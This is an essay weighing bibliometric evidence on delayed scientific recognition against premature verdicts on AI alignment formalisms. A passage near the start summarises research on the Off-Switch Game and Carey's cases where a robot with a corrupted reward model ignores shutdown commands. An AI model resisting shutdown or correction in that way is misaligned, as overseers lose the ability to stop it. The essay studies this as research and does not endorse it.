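# Delayed recognition in science and how long to wait before declaring an alignment formalism dead

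## Verdicts on alignment formalisms and the argument for waiting

Delayed recognition occurs when scientific work gets little attention for years after publication and a great deal later. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is the usual example. The pattern is relevant to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Some researchers have concluded that particular mathematical frameworks in the field, or the mathematical approach as a whole, have failed. Others reply that experts have often written off good ideas too soon. Whether the history of science is a reason to delay the verdict depends on what exactly the verdict is and how often dismissed ideas later gain recognition.

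### What a formalism does

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the worry behind alignment research to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should make sure it is the purpose they actually have. They also repeat a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the policy that earns the most reward is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the problem as a mismatch between what people actually want from a system and the substitute goal they train it on, and describes the field as still lacking a general theory of how the two are related.

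An alignment formalism is a mathematical framework (definitions, theorems, models) meant to state or solve part of this problem. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an assistant that is uncertain about its user's goals as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's actual reward, but only the human can see the number θ on which that reward depends.

In their illustration, the two players make office supplies. θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human prefers paperclips to staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human moves first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. If the human considered only her own two items, she would make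 two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth 1. A robot that expects her to act this way learns only that θ is above one half. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2, so a person can benefit from acting slightly against her own taste to teach the machine. This conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute at least one of them.

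In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same kind of model to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. They proved that, in general, a robot facing a rational human never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either way. But a robot that is certain what the human wants, and doubts her ability to choose well, does better not to defer. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

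### Four meanings of "it failed"

Someone who says a formalism of this kind failed may mean that its mathematics is wrong, that its assumptions do not fit real AI systems, that it is right but gives no usable method, or that it is not worth funding or a career now. People switch between these claims, even though evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Errors in the mathematics are the easiest to establish, and waiting does not repair them. Programs such as Lean can now check a proof line by line, but *Turing Agent* (2026) warns that AI agents sometimes change a theorem while translating it for Lean, so the checked proof may not establish the original claim. Even a faithfully translated theorem may not address the research question. According to *VALG* (2026), systems that search for formal proofs generally take the target statement as fixed and do not decide whether it is still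 a meaningful answer to that question. Correct mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a formalism is about the right thing.

A correct theorem can also count against a line of research. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet all five standard conditions of corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction and shutdown) across the class of environments the proof covers. The rest of the paper presents an alternative that uses several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ranked above the task. An impossibility theorem rules out only what is in its statement, so critics who want to rule out more need a further argument.

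*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects to the assumptions behind the earlier theorems, so rechecking the proofs would not answer it. The paper constructs small games in which a programmer's error has corrupted the robot's model of human reward, and the robot then has no incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey grants that the theorems apply if the designers have made no such errors, but argues that designers cannot count on this, least of all in the emergencies for which people want an off switch.

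A formalism may also be sound and suited to its problem without yielding a practical algorithm. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, report that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games, as these two-player models are now called, for complex settings because planning under uncertainty about the goal looked intractable and the assistant also needed an accurate model of human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a working assistant for a Minecraft building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20. This overturned the verdict that assistance games were impractical, at least for that setting. It did not answer Carey's objection, because a better way of solving a model does not make the model correct.

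Whether to fund work on a formalism, or spend a career on it, depends on the alternatives and the time available as much as on the formalism itself. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up agent foundations, the search for mathematical theories of goal-directed agents that largely leave open how those agents are built. It moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and in 2024 it made policy and communications its top focus because it considered them the most promising way to serve its mission at that time. That was a decision about where to put effort, and it would have made equal sense if every theorem from the earlier years were true and apt. In the comments under Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on the alignment field, an early contributor to agent foundations sees little connection between that research and the AI systems now under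 development, but treats funding as a separate question and leaves it to others.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a framework with known faults may still be worth funding. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* defends this view using the history of science. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's.

### Dormant and dead

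A formalism is dormant when few people work on it but nothing has refuted or replaced it. It is dead when further work is very unlikely to make it useful, for a reason that somebody can state. A lack of researchers doesn't count as such a reason, but "it requires an error-free model of human values, and no one will ever have one" does, whether or not it is a good one. Stating the reason also lets later readers see what would have to change for the formalism to be worth reconsidering.

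Under these definitions, an irreparable error or a permanent mismatch with the systems people build can kill a formalism. Lacking a method kills it only if there is reason to think that none will be found. Losing funding makes it dormant at most. Assistance games are currently neither dormant nor dead, because recent papers, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), develop them further.

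However, an active research programme may still be degenerating. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos made this point about Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of how facts can partly confirm scientific theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts. Each sub-problem Carnap solved produced more sub-problems, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. In the extreme case, researchers solve only problems that they created while working on the original one. The test suits alignment formalisms fairly well, because Carnap's programme was also mathematical and made no empirical predictions that could fail.

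But Lakatos also insisted that degenerating programmes sometimes recover, and he gave no point at which scientists must give one up. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* records that Paul Feyerabend therefore called Lakatos's methodology "anarchism in disguise". The same charge applies to any advice to be patient. Advocates of waiting have proposed a rule only if they can describe what a dead formalism would look like.

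### The argument and its premises

Nobody appears to have published work applying the bibliometric evidence on delayed recognition (statistics on publications and citations) to alignment theory. The closest is *Science advances one funeral at a time*, a short post that lists scientists whose colleagues dismissed them, such as Barbara McClintock and Alfred Wegener, and urges alignment researchers to pursue ideas that sound ridiculous. It does not count the ideas that colleagues were right to dismiss. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from parts that different people published separately.

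1. Some work that scientists later judged important met with neglect or rejection for decades.
2. Competent judges at the time could not tell that work from work that deserved neglect.
3. Alignment formalisms resemble that work in the relevant ways.
4. Closing a good line of research by mistake costs more than keeping a bad one open.

Therefore, researchers should withhold early verdicts of death.

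Nature's *Wakey wakey*, an editorial on neglected papers, mentions the conventional view that citations in the first five years are enough to gauge a paper's reach. The argument for waiting before declaring a formalism dead is narrower than it may seem. It is not a reason to keep quiet about a false step in a proof, and a funder can accept it in full and still spend the money elsewhere.

Premise 1 is true, and Mendel's case alone is enough to establish it. But its "some" is too weak to support much. The argument needs a base rate, the share of all comparable cases in which recognition eventually came. The bibliometrician Wolfgang Glänzel, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, holds that actual examples are rare. Alessandro Flammini, who co-wrote a large citation study, says in *Like Sleeping Beauty, some research lies dormant for decades, study finds* (2015) that delayed recognition occurs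 on a wide and continuous range and is not confined to extraordinary cases. The two positions are closer than they sound. If no natural boundary separates a slow paper from a "sleeping beauty" (a paper whose citations show delayed recognition), the number of sleeping beauties depends on where one draws the line.

On premise 2, *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* describes a new sleeping beauty as indistinguishable from ordinary papers. But that description applies to papers in a citation network, and a competent judge can also read the paper. Comparing critics' written objections with what changed later would be better evidence. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective objects that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo answers that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, and that messy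 subjects and subjects nobody yet understands look alike to the people studying them, while conceding that some fields do stay messy. Against this, a mathematician commenting on *Science advances one funeral at a time* recalls that most of the exciting claims experts dismissed in fields the commenter followed, including the faster-than-light neutrino and the room-temperature superconductor, were false.

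*Neglect*, an essay by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, uses a calculation to argue that critics discard too much. The calculation assumes a chain of reasoning with 1,000 links, of which 0.5% are flawed, and a critic who misjudges 2% of the links. The critic will flag about 4.9 of the 5 flawed links and about 19.9 of the 995 sound ones, so fewer than one in five flagged links is flawed. The arithmetic is correct, but the result comes almost entirely from the assumption that 995 of the 1,000 links are sound, for which the essay offers no evidence. If half the links were flawed, the same critic would be right about 98% of the links they flagged. For the same reason, premise 2 supports waiting less than it seems to. If judges cannot tell good neglected work from bad, the chance that a given dormant formalism is good is the base rate, and where that is low, a judge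 who declares all of them dead will usually be right.

Premise 3 requires case-by-case comparison. The main question is whether the earlier idea lacked something outside itself, such as computing power, data or an algorithm, or faced an objection that still stands. Assistance games in Minecraft look like the former, since a new algorithm got them working. The analogy with delayed discoveries is also imperfect. Genes jumped between chromosomes in maize whether or not geneticists believed McClintock, but an alignment formalism is partly a proposal about how to build something, and engineers may build something else to which it does not apply.

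Premise 4 depends on what "keeping open" means. If it means leaving the papers in a library, which costs nothing, the premise is hardly disputable. It is harder to defend if it means paying a team, because even though theorists need little computing power, they could be doing other safety work. The benefit also depends on timing. McClintock made her discovery in 1948 and received the Nobel Prize in 1983, and the delay did not make the biology any less true, but a formalism that first proves useful 35 years from now cannot help align systems that companies build in the next five.

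## How delayed recognition is measured and what ends it

Estimating a base rate for delayed recognition requires first deciding which papers count as late-recognized. Bibliometricians do this by counting how many papers cite a given paper in each year after publication and comparing that history with the usual one, which peaks within a few years and then declines.

### Length, depth and intensity

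*Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) introduced the term "sleeping beauty" and describes delayed recognition with three variables. The length of sleep is the number of years in which a paper gets hardly any citations. The depth of sleep is the average number of citations a year during that period. An average of at most one is a deep sleep, and an average between one and two is a less deep one. The intensity of the awakening is the average number of citations a year over the next four years. Van Raan looked at sleeps of five to ten years and excluded self-citations. A paper in deep sleep for ten years could therefore have at most 10 citations from that period, and it needed at least 21 in the following four years to reach the lowest class of awakening.

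The most extreme case in van Raan's search was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans. Supergravity is a family of theories that join gravity to a conjectured symmetry between the particles that make up matter and those that carry forces. The paper got no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. Its prince, the later paper whose citation drew attention to it, was a 1995 article by Joseph Polchinski. According to van Raan, who consulted both men, Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon in Romans's paper when string theorists were readier for it. A colleague then remembered the older paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara.

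So physicists rediscovered the idea before they noticed Romans's paper. Romans went ten years without credit, but the neglect may have done little harm to physics, since Polchinski found the idea without him. The case is at least as consistent with the view that somebody will find a good idea again once the field is ready for it as with the view that a good idea was nearly lost. If good ideas do get found again, declaring a formalism dead early does less damage than premise 4 assumes.

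Van Raan's boundaries are a matter of choice. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes that a paper with ten quiet years and then five citations a year for five years could satisfy such criteria, though few people would find its history remarkable.

### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, set out to avoid such boundaries by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient B. Write cₜ for the citations a paper gets in year t after publication, m for the year in which its yearly citations peak, and p for the number it gets in that year. Now draw a straight line from the paper's citations in year 0 to its peak. The height of the line in year t is

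ℓₜ = c₀ + (p − c₀) · t / m

and B adds up, over every year from 0 to m,

(ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

The numerator is the paper's shortfall in citations that year, compared with a paper whose citations climbed steadily to the same peak. The denominator is the paper's own citations that year, or 1 if it had none, so even a few early citations lower the score a good deal. Years after the peak do not count. A paper scores 0 if its citations climb steadily or peak in the year it appears, and below 0 if they rise quickly and then level off.

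Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 7, then 1, 10 and 20 in years 8, 9 and 10. The line from 0 citations in year 0 to 20 in year 10 rises by 2 a year. In the eight uncited years the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4, ..., 14, which sum to 56. Year 8 adds (16 − 1)/1 = 15, year 9 adds (18 − 10)/10 = 0.8, and year 10 adds nothing, so B = 71.8. A paper that rose steadily from 0 to 20 over the same years would have a B of 0. If the first paper had instead received 2 citations in each of years 1 to 8, its B would be 28.8.

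The awakening time is the year, up to the peak, in which the paper's point on the graph lies farthest from the line. Ke and colleagues measure the distance at right angles to the line:

dₜ = |(p − c₀)t − m·cₜ + m·c₀| / √((p − c₀)² + m²).

The denominator is the same in every year, so the awakening year is the one with the largest vertical gap between the line and the citations. In the example, the gap is 14 in year 7, 15 in year 8 and 8 in year 9, so the awakening is in year 8.

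B has no thresholds, but it depends on scale. If every count in the example were ten times higher, as might happen in a field ten times the size, B would rise from 71.8 to 575.8. The total shortfall in the uncited years would grow from 56 to 560, because the divisor there stays at 1, while the later terms would not change. In the data of Ke and colleagues, a score of 71.8 puts a paper in the top 1% and 575.8 puts it among the top 1,000 of more than 22 million, even though the two curves have the same shape and awakening year.

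The growth of the literature also raises B. The yearly number of papers in van Raan's database rose from 656,991 in 1980 to 1,046,839 in 2000, doubling about every 30 years. A paper that got one citation in its first year and then kept a constant share of the citations in a literature growing at that rate would get eight a year by year 90. Ignoring rounding, its B would be about 37, which is also enough for the top 1%, although nobody had neglected or rediscovered the paper. Few papers keep a constant share for 90 years, so this cannot explain most high scores, but it gives reason to distrust comparisons between old papers and new ones. Van Raan adjusted for the growth of the literature, but Ke and colleagues did not build such an adjustment into B, and they concede that comparing scores across disciplines or ages may be problematic.

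### No natural cut-off

Ke and colleagues computed B for 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science, a citation database covering most research fields, and separately for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. The full Web of Science set held about 35 million papers published between 1900 and 2011, but the analysis left out every paper without a citation. This affects any base rate of delayed recognition, because the uncited papers include those that were neglected and never recognized.

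Scores ranged from −12.02 to 11,600. Most were low, and the number of papers fell smoothly as B rose, which is what Flammini, a co-author, meant by a continuous range. In the physics data, the upper part of the distribution roughly follows a power law, so each doubling of the score cuts the number of papers by about the same factor. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, a follow-up to van Raan's article, reports the same pattern.

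B picks out the papers that people think of as cases of delayed recognition. Sidney Redner had earlier used fixed thresholds for publication date, citations and age of citations to list 12 "revived classics" in physics. Six are in the top ten by B, and the other six rank between 45th and 218th out of 384,649 papers.

### Could it be chance?

Some papers would have odd citation histories even if scientists cited at random. Ke and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on the physics data.

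One model started with the real citation network and repeatedly swapped the targets of two randomly chosen citations, never allowing a paper to cite one from a later year. This changed when each paper was cited but kept its total number of citations the same. The highest B in the shuffled network was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real one. The other model started with the 182 papers from 1893 to 1897 and rebuilt the literature year by year, adding as many papers and references as physicists actually published. Each new reference went to an earlier paper with a probability proportional to one plus the citations that paper already had, so highly cited papers tended to gain more citations. This model also produced a much narrower range of B scores than the real network.

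However, both models leave out subject matter. Physicists cite papers about whatever they are working on, so when a subject revives, its old papers gain citations together. Five of the nine highest-scoring physics papers concern double exchange, a way for electrons to hop between ions in magnetic crystals, and all five have 1994 as their awakening year. *Kissed by a prince* (Physics Today, 2015) connects this to a Siemens team's discovery, published around then, that a magnetic field can greatly change the electrical resistance of the same kind of crystal. The failure of the lottery models is good evidence that extreme awakenings have causes, but not that the cause is always the paper's merit.

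Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, used an established model of citation as a random process to ask whether chance alone could produce delayed recognition. He found that moderate awakenings are to be expected by chance, if the model and its settings are suitable. He could not show this for papers that lie dormant for a long time and then burst into activity. He suggested that the model, which he had designed for small and uniform sets of papers, may not fit a huge mixed collection, or that the extreme papers may really have been ahead of their time. Since van Raan found that mild awakenings vastly outnumber strong ones, a count with a low cut-off will include many papers whose revival may need no explanation beyond chance.

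### What the highest scores look like

These are five of the fifteen highest-scoring papers in all fields, from the data of Ke and colleagues:

| Rank | Authors | Subject | B | Published | Awakening year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freundlich | How dissolved substances stick to solids | 11,600 | 1906 | 2002 |
| 2 | Hummers and Offeman | A recipe for graphite oxide | 10,769 | 1958 | 2007 |
| 6 | Pearson | Fitting lines and planes to points in space | 3,978 | 1901 | 2002 |
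| 10 | Wilson | Margins of error for a proportion | 2,736 | 1927 | 1999 |
| 14 | Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen | Whether quantum mechanics is a complete theory | 2,258 | 1935 | 1994 |

Pearson's paper introduced principal component analysis, now a standard way to summarize many measurements with a few. Hummers and Offeman's recipe became useful for making graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

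Thirteen of the top fifteen have awakening years between 1994 and 2007. This is partly a result of the method. The data end in 2011 and B rises with the length of the sleep, so the highest scores tend to go to old papers with awakening years near the end of the data. The awakening year also depends on the database. For the paper by Einstein and his co-authors, it is 1994 in the Web of Science but 1987 in the physics journals alone.

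It is also hard to call that paper neglected, since Niels Bohr published a reply under the same title within months. John Watson's 1913 manifesto for behaviourism, "Psychology as the behaviorist views it", has a B of 521 and an awakening year of 1968, although behaviourism had by then been a leading school of American psychology for decades. A high B means that citations came late, but scientists may have known, taught and argued about the work all along.

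The opposite error occurs when an idea wins recognition but the paper that introduced it does not. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, gives an example in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* (1990). J. C. Mottram and W. Cramer proposed in 1923 that the sex glands make a hormone that acts on the pituitary, and D. Roy McCullagh named it inhibin in 1932. Some attempts to repeat the early experiments failed, and interest faded until new evidence began to appear around 1965. When research on inhibin grew rapidly in the 1970s, citations of McCullagh's paper rose sharply, but citations of the 1923 paper hardly changed.

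The 1980 essay in which Garfield first used the term "delayed recognition" is another test of the measures. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, report that through 2004 it had received 10 citations from other people and 20 from Garfield himself. It was cited more often later, with 3, 7, 7 and 3 citations in the years 2007 to 2010. By then Garfield had become a sceptic, having written with Glänzel the 2004 article that calls delayed recognition a myth.

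Whether the essay is a sleeping beauty depends on the definition. It fails Garfield's own test, which requires few citations by age 10 and ten times as many by age 20. Mir and Ausloos call it a clear case by van Raan's criteria, but it looks closer to borderline. Its 20 citations in four years are one short of the lowest class in van Raan's 2004 study. They average exactly five a year, and a later version of the criteria requires more than five. The essay's beauty coefficient (B) is 159.55 if measured to its 2018 peak, or 144.62 if measured to an equal peak in 2023.

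Even the raw citation count is uncertain. Mir and Ausloos found 45 citations of the essay in Scopus, 93 in the Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar. They also report that the Web of Science had credited the citations of 52 articles from Garfield's magazine to one editorial about his institute's new building. These problems are worse for work published outside ordinary journals, as much alignment research is, so a low citation count for an alignment formalism is weak evidence that people have ignored it.

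### Why recognition comes late

Citation curves show a delay but not its cause. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, distinguish discoveries that scientists passively neglect from those they actively resist. Different things could end neglect and resistance, so anyone arguing from historical cases needs to identify which cause applies.

Obscurity means that the people who could use the work never come across it. In 1946 Otto Bessey, Oliver Lowry and M. J. Brock published a way to measure an enzyme in blood. As Garfield recounts, they had found before publishing that two researchers in Japan, Ohmori and Fujita, had already used the same chemical for the same purpose. They published anyway because their procedure was simpler, needed less blood plasma and would appear in a journal with a wider circulation. By 1988 their paper had more than 2,200 citations, while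 Ohmori's had 66 and Fujita's had fewer than 50. Better indexing and searching can fix obscurity without anyone having to change their mind. Obscurity is a poor explanation for the neglect of a formalism that critics have read and written about.

Resistance means that the relevant people know the work and reject it. The sociologist Bernard Barber wrote about this in a 1961 article, "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", noting in the subtitle that religious and ideological resistance had received more scrutiny. According to Mir and Ausloos's summary, Barber found that scientists resisted new ideas because of conflict with the science of the day, professional specialization and the standing of the discoverer. One example is Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts. One journal rejected it, it lost a prize competition, and by Ahlquist's account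 another journal took it only because he was friends with a leading physiologist. It averaged 8 citations a year for a decade and reached 134 in 1967. Ahlquist thought the reason was obvious in hindsight, since the concept did not fit the ideas about adrenaline that had developed since 1890.

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent described a different problem, premature discovery. He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 demonstration that genes are made of DNA. Geneticists knew about it and discussed it, but did not know what to do with it. At a 1950 symposium on fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave it more than a passing mention.

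The obstacle was biologists' belief that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, since such a chain cannot carry information. Then Erwin Chargaff showed that the proportions of the four units vary between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus infecting a bacterium injects mostly DNA and leaves most of its protein outside. This time the effect was immediate, because geneticists could now see how DNA might carry hereditary information. Stent explains the 35-year neglect of Mendel's work in a similar way. Biologists in 1865 knew of nothing in the cell that behaved like Mendel's hereditary units, but by the end of the century they had seen chromosomes divide.

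Premature discoveries can meet resistance. Between 1914 and 1916, Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He assumed that the force on a molecule does not depend on the other molecules nearby, and he had strong experimental evidence for the theory. But physicists had just learned how important electrical forces are in matter, and they concluded that electrical attraction must be involved, which contradicted his assumption. Polanyi believed that continuing to defend the theory would have ended his career.

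Quantum mechanics removed the objection in the 1930s, but scientists had dismissed the theory so firmly as a crackpot idea that they did not rediscover it until the 1950s, about twenty years later. That delay is a better argument for recording the reasons for a verdict than for withholding the verdict. Polanyi himself thought the rejection "could not have been avoided", because scientists must presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong, or they would spend their time on endless false leads.

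Stent holds that people can recognize prematurity at the time as well as in hindsight, but recognizing that a claim is premature doesn't show that it is true. His examples from 1972 included extrasensory perception and reports that an untrained animal could acquire a memory from an extract of a trained animal's tissue. Neither claim connected to accepted knowledge, and Stent noted that the memory results had been hard to repeat and might be false. Calling an alignment formalism premature likewise explains why others ignore it but gives no reason to think it is right.

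A missing ingredient is the easiest cause to check from outside. Colleagues may understand and accept the work but lack something they need to use or test it. In 1951, Thomas Anderson published a method for preparing specimens so that they keep their three-dimensional shape under an electron microscope. According to Anderson, everyone knew about it from the pictures he showed at meetings. It became popular only when scanning electron microscopes became practical, and its citations first passed ten a year in the 19th year after publication. Philip Wallace calculated in 1947 how electrons would behave in a single layer of graphite, and citations rose sharply after physicists learned in 2003 how to make such layers. According to Physics Today, the sleeping beauties it discusses analysed systems that experimenters could not yet build but could imagine building. Neural networks are an example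 from AI, because they needed more computing power and data.

Avery's critics would have had to give up a belief, while Wallace's readers needed a sample of graphene. A forecaster can track a missing ingredient like graphene by asking how fast it is getting cheaper or closer to being available. But a missing ingredient can also be an excuse, and a defender who can't name it or say what people would do with it is only asking for more time.

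A discovery can also go unmade for decades after scientists have what they need to make it. Zuckerman and Lederberg call such discoveries "postmature". Their example is Joshua Lederberg's own discovery with Edward Tatum, in 1946, that bacteria can exchange genes sexually. The technique they used was available in principle by 1908, but bacteriologists worked on disease, geneticists worked on larger organisms, and nearly everyone assumed that bacteria reproduce only by dividing.

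Browning had used a similar technique on a different organism around 1908 and got a negative result. Even in the right species, *E. coli*, only about 5% of strains show the exchange under the methods of 1946, so someone who picked a strain at random would probably have failed. A single failed attempt to apply an idea is very weak evidence against it when the attempt would probably have failed even if the idea was good.

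Features visible early may predict some of the delay. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mapped which concepts appear together in more than 34 million papers and picked out the 0.84% that link two concepts in a way that closes a loop around an unexplored area. These papers get fewer citations than others in their first five years but more over twenty, and they score higher on the sleeping-beauty index. This weakens premise 2 a little, but the result is an average over a very large sample and would be a poor guide to any one formalism.

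### Recognition from another field

Among the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from journals in other disciplines. Papers with lower scores had a much smaller share of outside citations. Ke and colleagues suggest that many awakenings happen when a community in another field discovers that an old paper is relevant to its work. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, however, found that high-impact pairs of sleeping beauty and prince were more likely to be in the same field. The two results are compatible because the first covers all the papers that cite the sleeping beauty, while the second covers only the prince, the paper that set off the revival.

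Outsiders who take up a neglected paper often want it for a new purpose. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a model of how conflict splits small groups, based on a social network he had studied. The paper attracted little notice for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used Zachary's network to test a method for finding communities in graphs, and it became a standard benchmark in network science. Later papers cited Zachary's for the data, so those citations are little evidence of whether his model of conflict was any good. An alignment formalism could likewise receive thousands of citations from economists or logicians without helping to make AI systems act as intended.

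## How often neglected papers are later recognized

A base rate for delayed recognition requires a complete set of papers and enough years to see what became of them. To find how many papers go nearly uncited at first and become highly cited later, Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better late than never?* (2003), took about 450,000 papers from the 1980 volume of the Science Citation Index and traced their citations through 2000.

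### The papers of 1980

Their first test required at most one citation in the first three years and at least 100 afterwards, and 77 papers passed. But in a few journals 100 citations was only average, so they changed the second requirement to at least 50 citations and at least ten times the average for the paper's journal. Sixty papers passed this test, or 1.3 in 10,000. When they required at most two citations in the first five years, only 16 of the 60 remained, about 1 in 28,000.

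The journal requirement is demanding for papers in highly cited journals. A typical 1980 paper in the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had about 64 citations by 2000, so a neglected paper there needed almost 640 to count as highly cited. One qualified, with 732. In the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, where the average was about 4, 50 citations were enough.

Glänzel and his co-authors examined 15 of the 60 papers individually. One introduced the fractional Fourier transform, a generalization of the standard way to break a signal into frequencies. Its author cited it once in 1980, nobody else cited it until 1988, and it had 127 citations by 2000. Other cases are less convincing. A *Psychological Bulletin* paper on judging how well a statistical model fits its data appeared to have only one citation by the end of 1982 because the count left out the companion index for the social sciences.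 Articles in that index had cited the paper often since 1981, and more than 2,000 times by 2000. A German medical paper got its first citation in 1983 and none after 1991, for a total of 51.

The figure of 1.3 per 10,000 is a share of all papers, including those that did well from the start, but the relevant group for judging a neglected paper is smaller. About 40% of the 1980 papers, or 180,000, had no citations by the end of 1982, so the chance that a neglected paper would end up among the 60 was at most 1 in 3,000.

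Studies that follow papers for too short a time underestimate how many are eventually recognized. Biologists took about 35 years to recognize Mendel's work, so a study that stopped after 21 years would have counted it as unrecognized. Ke and colleagues, whose data cover more than a century, found many papers that became highly influential more than 50 years after publication.

### What a silent start means

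Glänzel and colleagues' figures imply that about 46% of the papers uncited in their first three years received a citation in the next 18, though they mistakenly write that less than a quarter did. In their data, 60% of all papers had a citation by the end of 1982, and 21.5% still had none in 2000. The remaining 18.5% got their first citation in between. Since 40% were uncited at the end of 1982, the share cited later was 18.5/40, or about 46%.

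Their "quarter" is a different quantity, the share of eventually cited papers whose first citation came late (18.5/78.5, or 24%). The same confusion affects their figures for longer silences:

| Years without a citation | Share cited later, as stated | Share cited later, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 25% | about 46% |
| 5 | under 12% | about 30% |
| 10 | about 3% | about 10% |

According to another sentence in the same article, 70% of the papers with no citations "between 1980 and 1994" stayed uncited. This supports the correction, because it fits the other figures only if 1994 is a misprint for 1984. In that case, 30% of the papers uncited for those five years were cited later.

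*The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, by Glänzel and Garfield, repeats the mistaken conclusion that a paper uncited for three to five years has quite a low chance of ever being cited. The chance is 30% to 46%, which is too high to call quite low.

However, the original pessimism is still justified if recognition means more than a single citation. Only 0.3% of the papers uncited through 1984 had more than 15 citations by 2000, compared with 25% of all papers. Papers first cited in the fourth year after publication averaged 17% as many citations as papers cited in their first year, and those first cited in the eleventh year averaged 5%. Papers first cited later had less time to collect citations, but adjusting for this raises the eleventh-year figure only to 11%.

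The same data also show what share of successful papers were uncited at first. Papers that were uncited for five years and later passed 15 citations make up about 0.09% of the total (0.3% of 31%), while all papers with more than 15 citations make up 25%. So about 1 in 270 of these fairly successful papers had gone five years without a citation. A reader who gave up on every paper still uncited after five years would have missed very few of them. But both calculations use citations as the measure of success, so a good paper that nobody ever cited counts as a correct rejection.

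Alignment formalisms are mathematical, and mathematicians cite slowly. About a third of the 1980 mathematics papers were still uncited in 2000. Of the rest, 60% were cited within three years and almost 80% within five. So about 47% of all the mathematics papers were uncited after five years, and about 13% were first cited later. A mathematics paper uncited after five years therefore had about a 29% chance of being cited by 2000, compared with 30% for papers in all fields. For papers uncited after three years, the chance was 44% in mathematics and 46% in all fields.

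Mathematics papers take longer to be cited. Nearly half had no citations after five years, compared with less than a third of papers overall. A mathematical formalism with no citations after five years is therefore less unusual than a medical paper with none, but it is no more likely to be recognized later.

Very late success may be more common in mathematics. Seven of the 60 papers were in that field, and Glänzel and his co-authors found the shares of mathematics, physics and engineering striking compared with those fields' shares of the database. Some of the other papers they examined were mathematical work published in another field's journal. For example, Jens Feder's model of how proteins settle on a solid surface appeared in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, and physicists took it up. But seven papers are too few to give a reliable rate.

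### Van Raan's counts and his equation

Van Raan counted papers that were rarely cited for years and then cited often, grouping them by how long and how deeply they had "slept." Of about a million articles from 1988, 48 woke after ten years of deep sleep, or about 1 in 21,000. In the next four years, 41 of them got 21 to 30 citations, six got 31 to 40, and one got 51 to 60. Another 311 woke after ten years of less deep sleep, which brings the combined rate to about 1 in 2,800.

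Van Raan summarized his measurements in an equation:

N ~ s^(−2.7) · cs^(2.5) · cw^(−6.6)

N is the number of papers that woke, s is the length of the sleep in years, cs measures citations during the sleep, and cw measures citations during the four years after it. The sign ~ means "is proportional to", so without a further constant the equation gives only ratios. For example, the last exponent means that doubling cw divides N by 2^6.6, or about 97.

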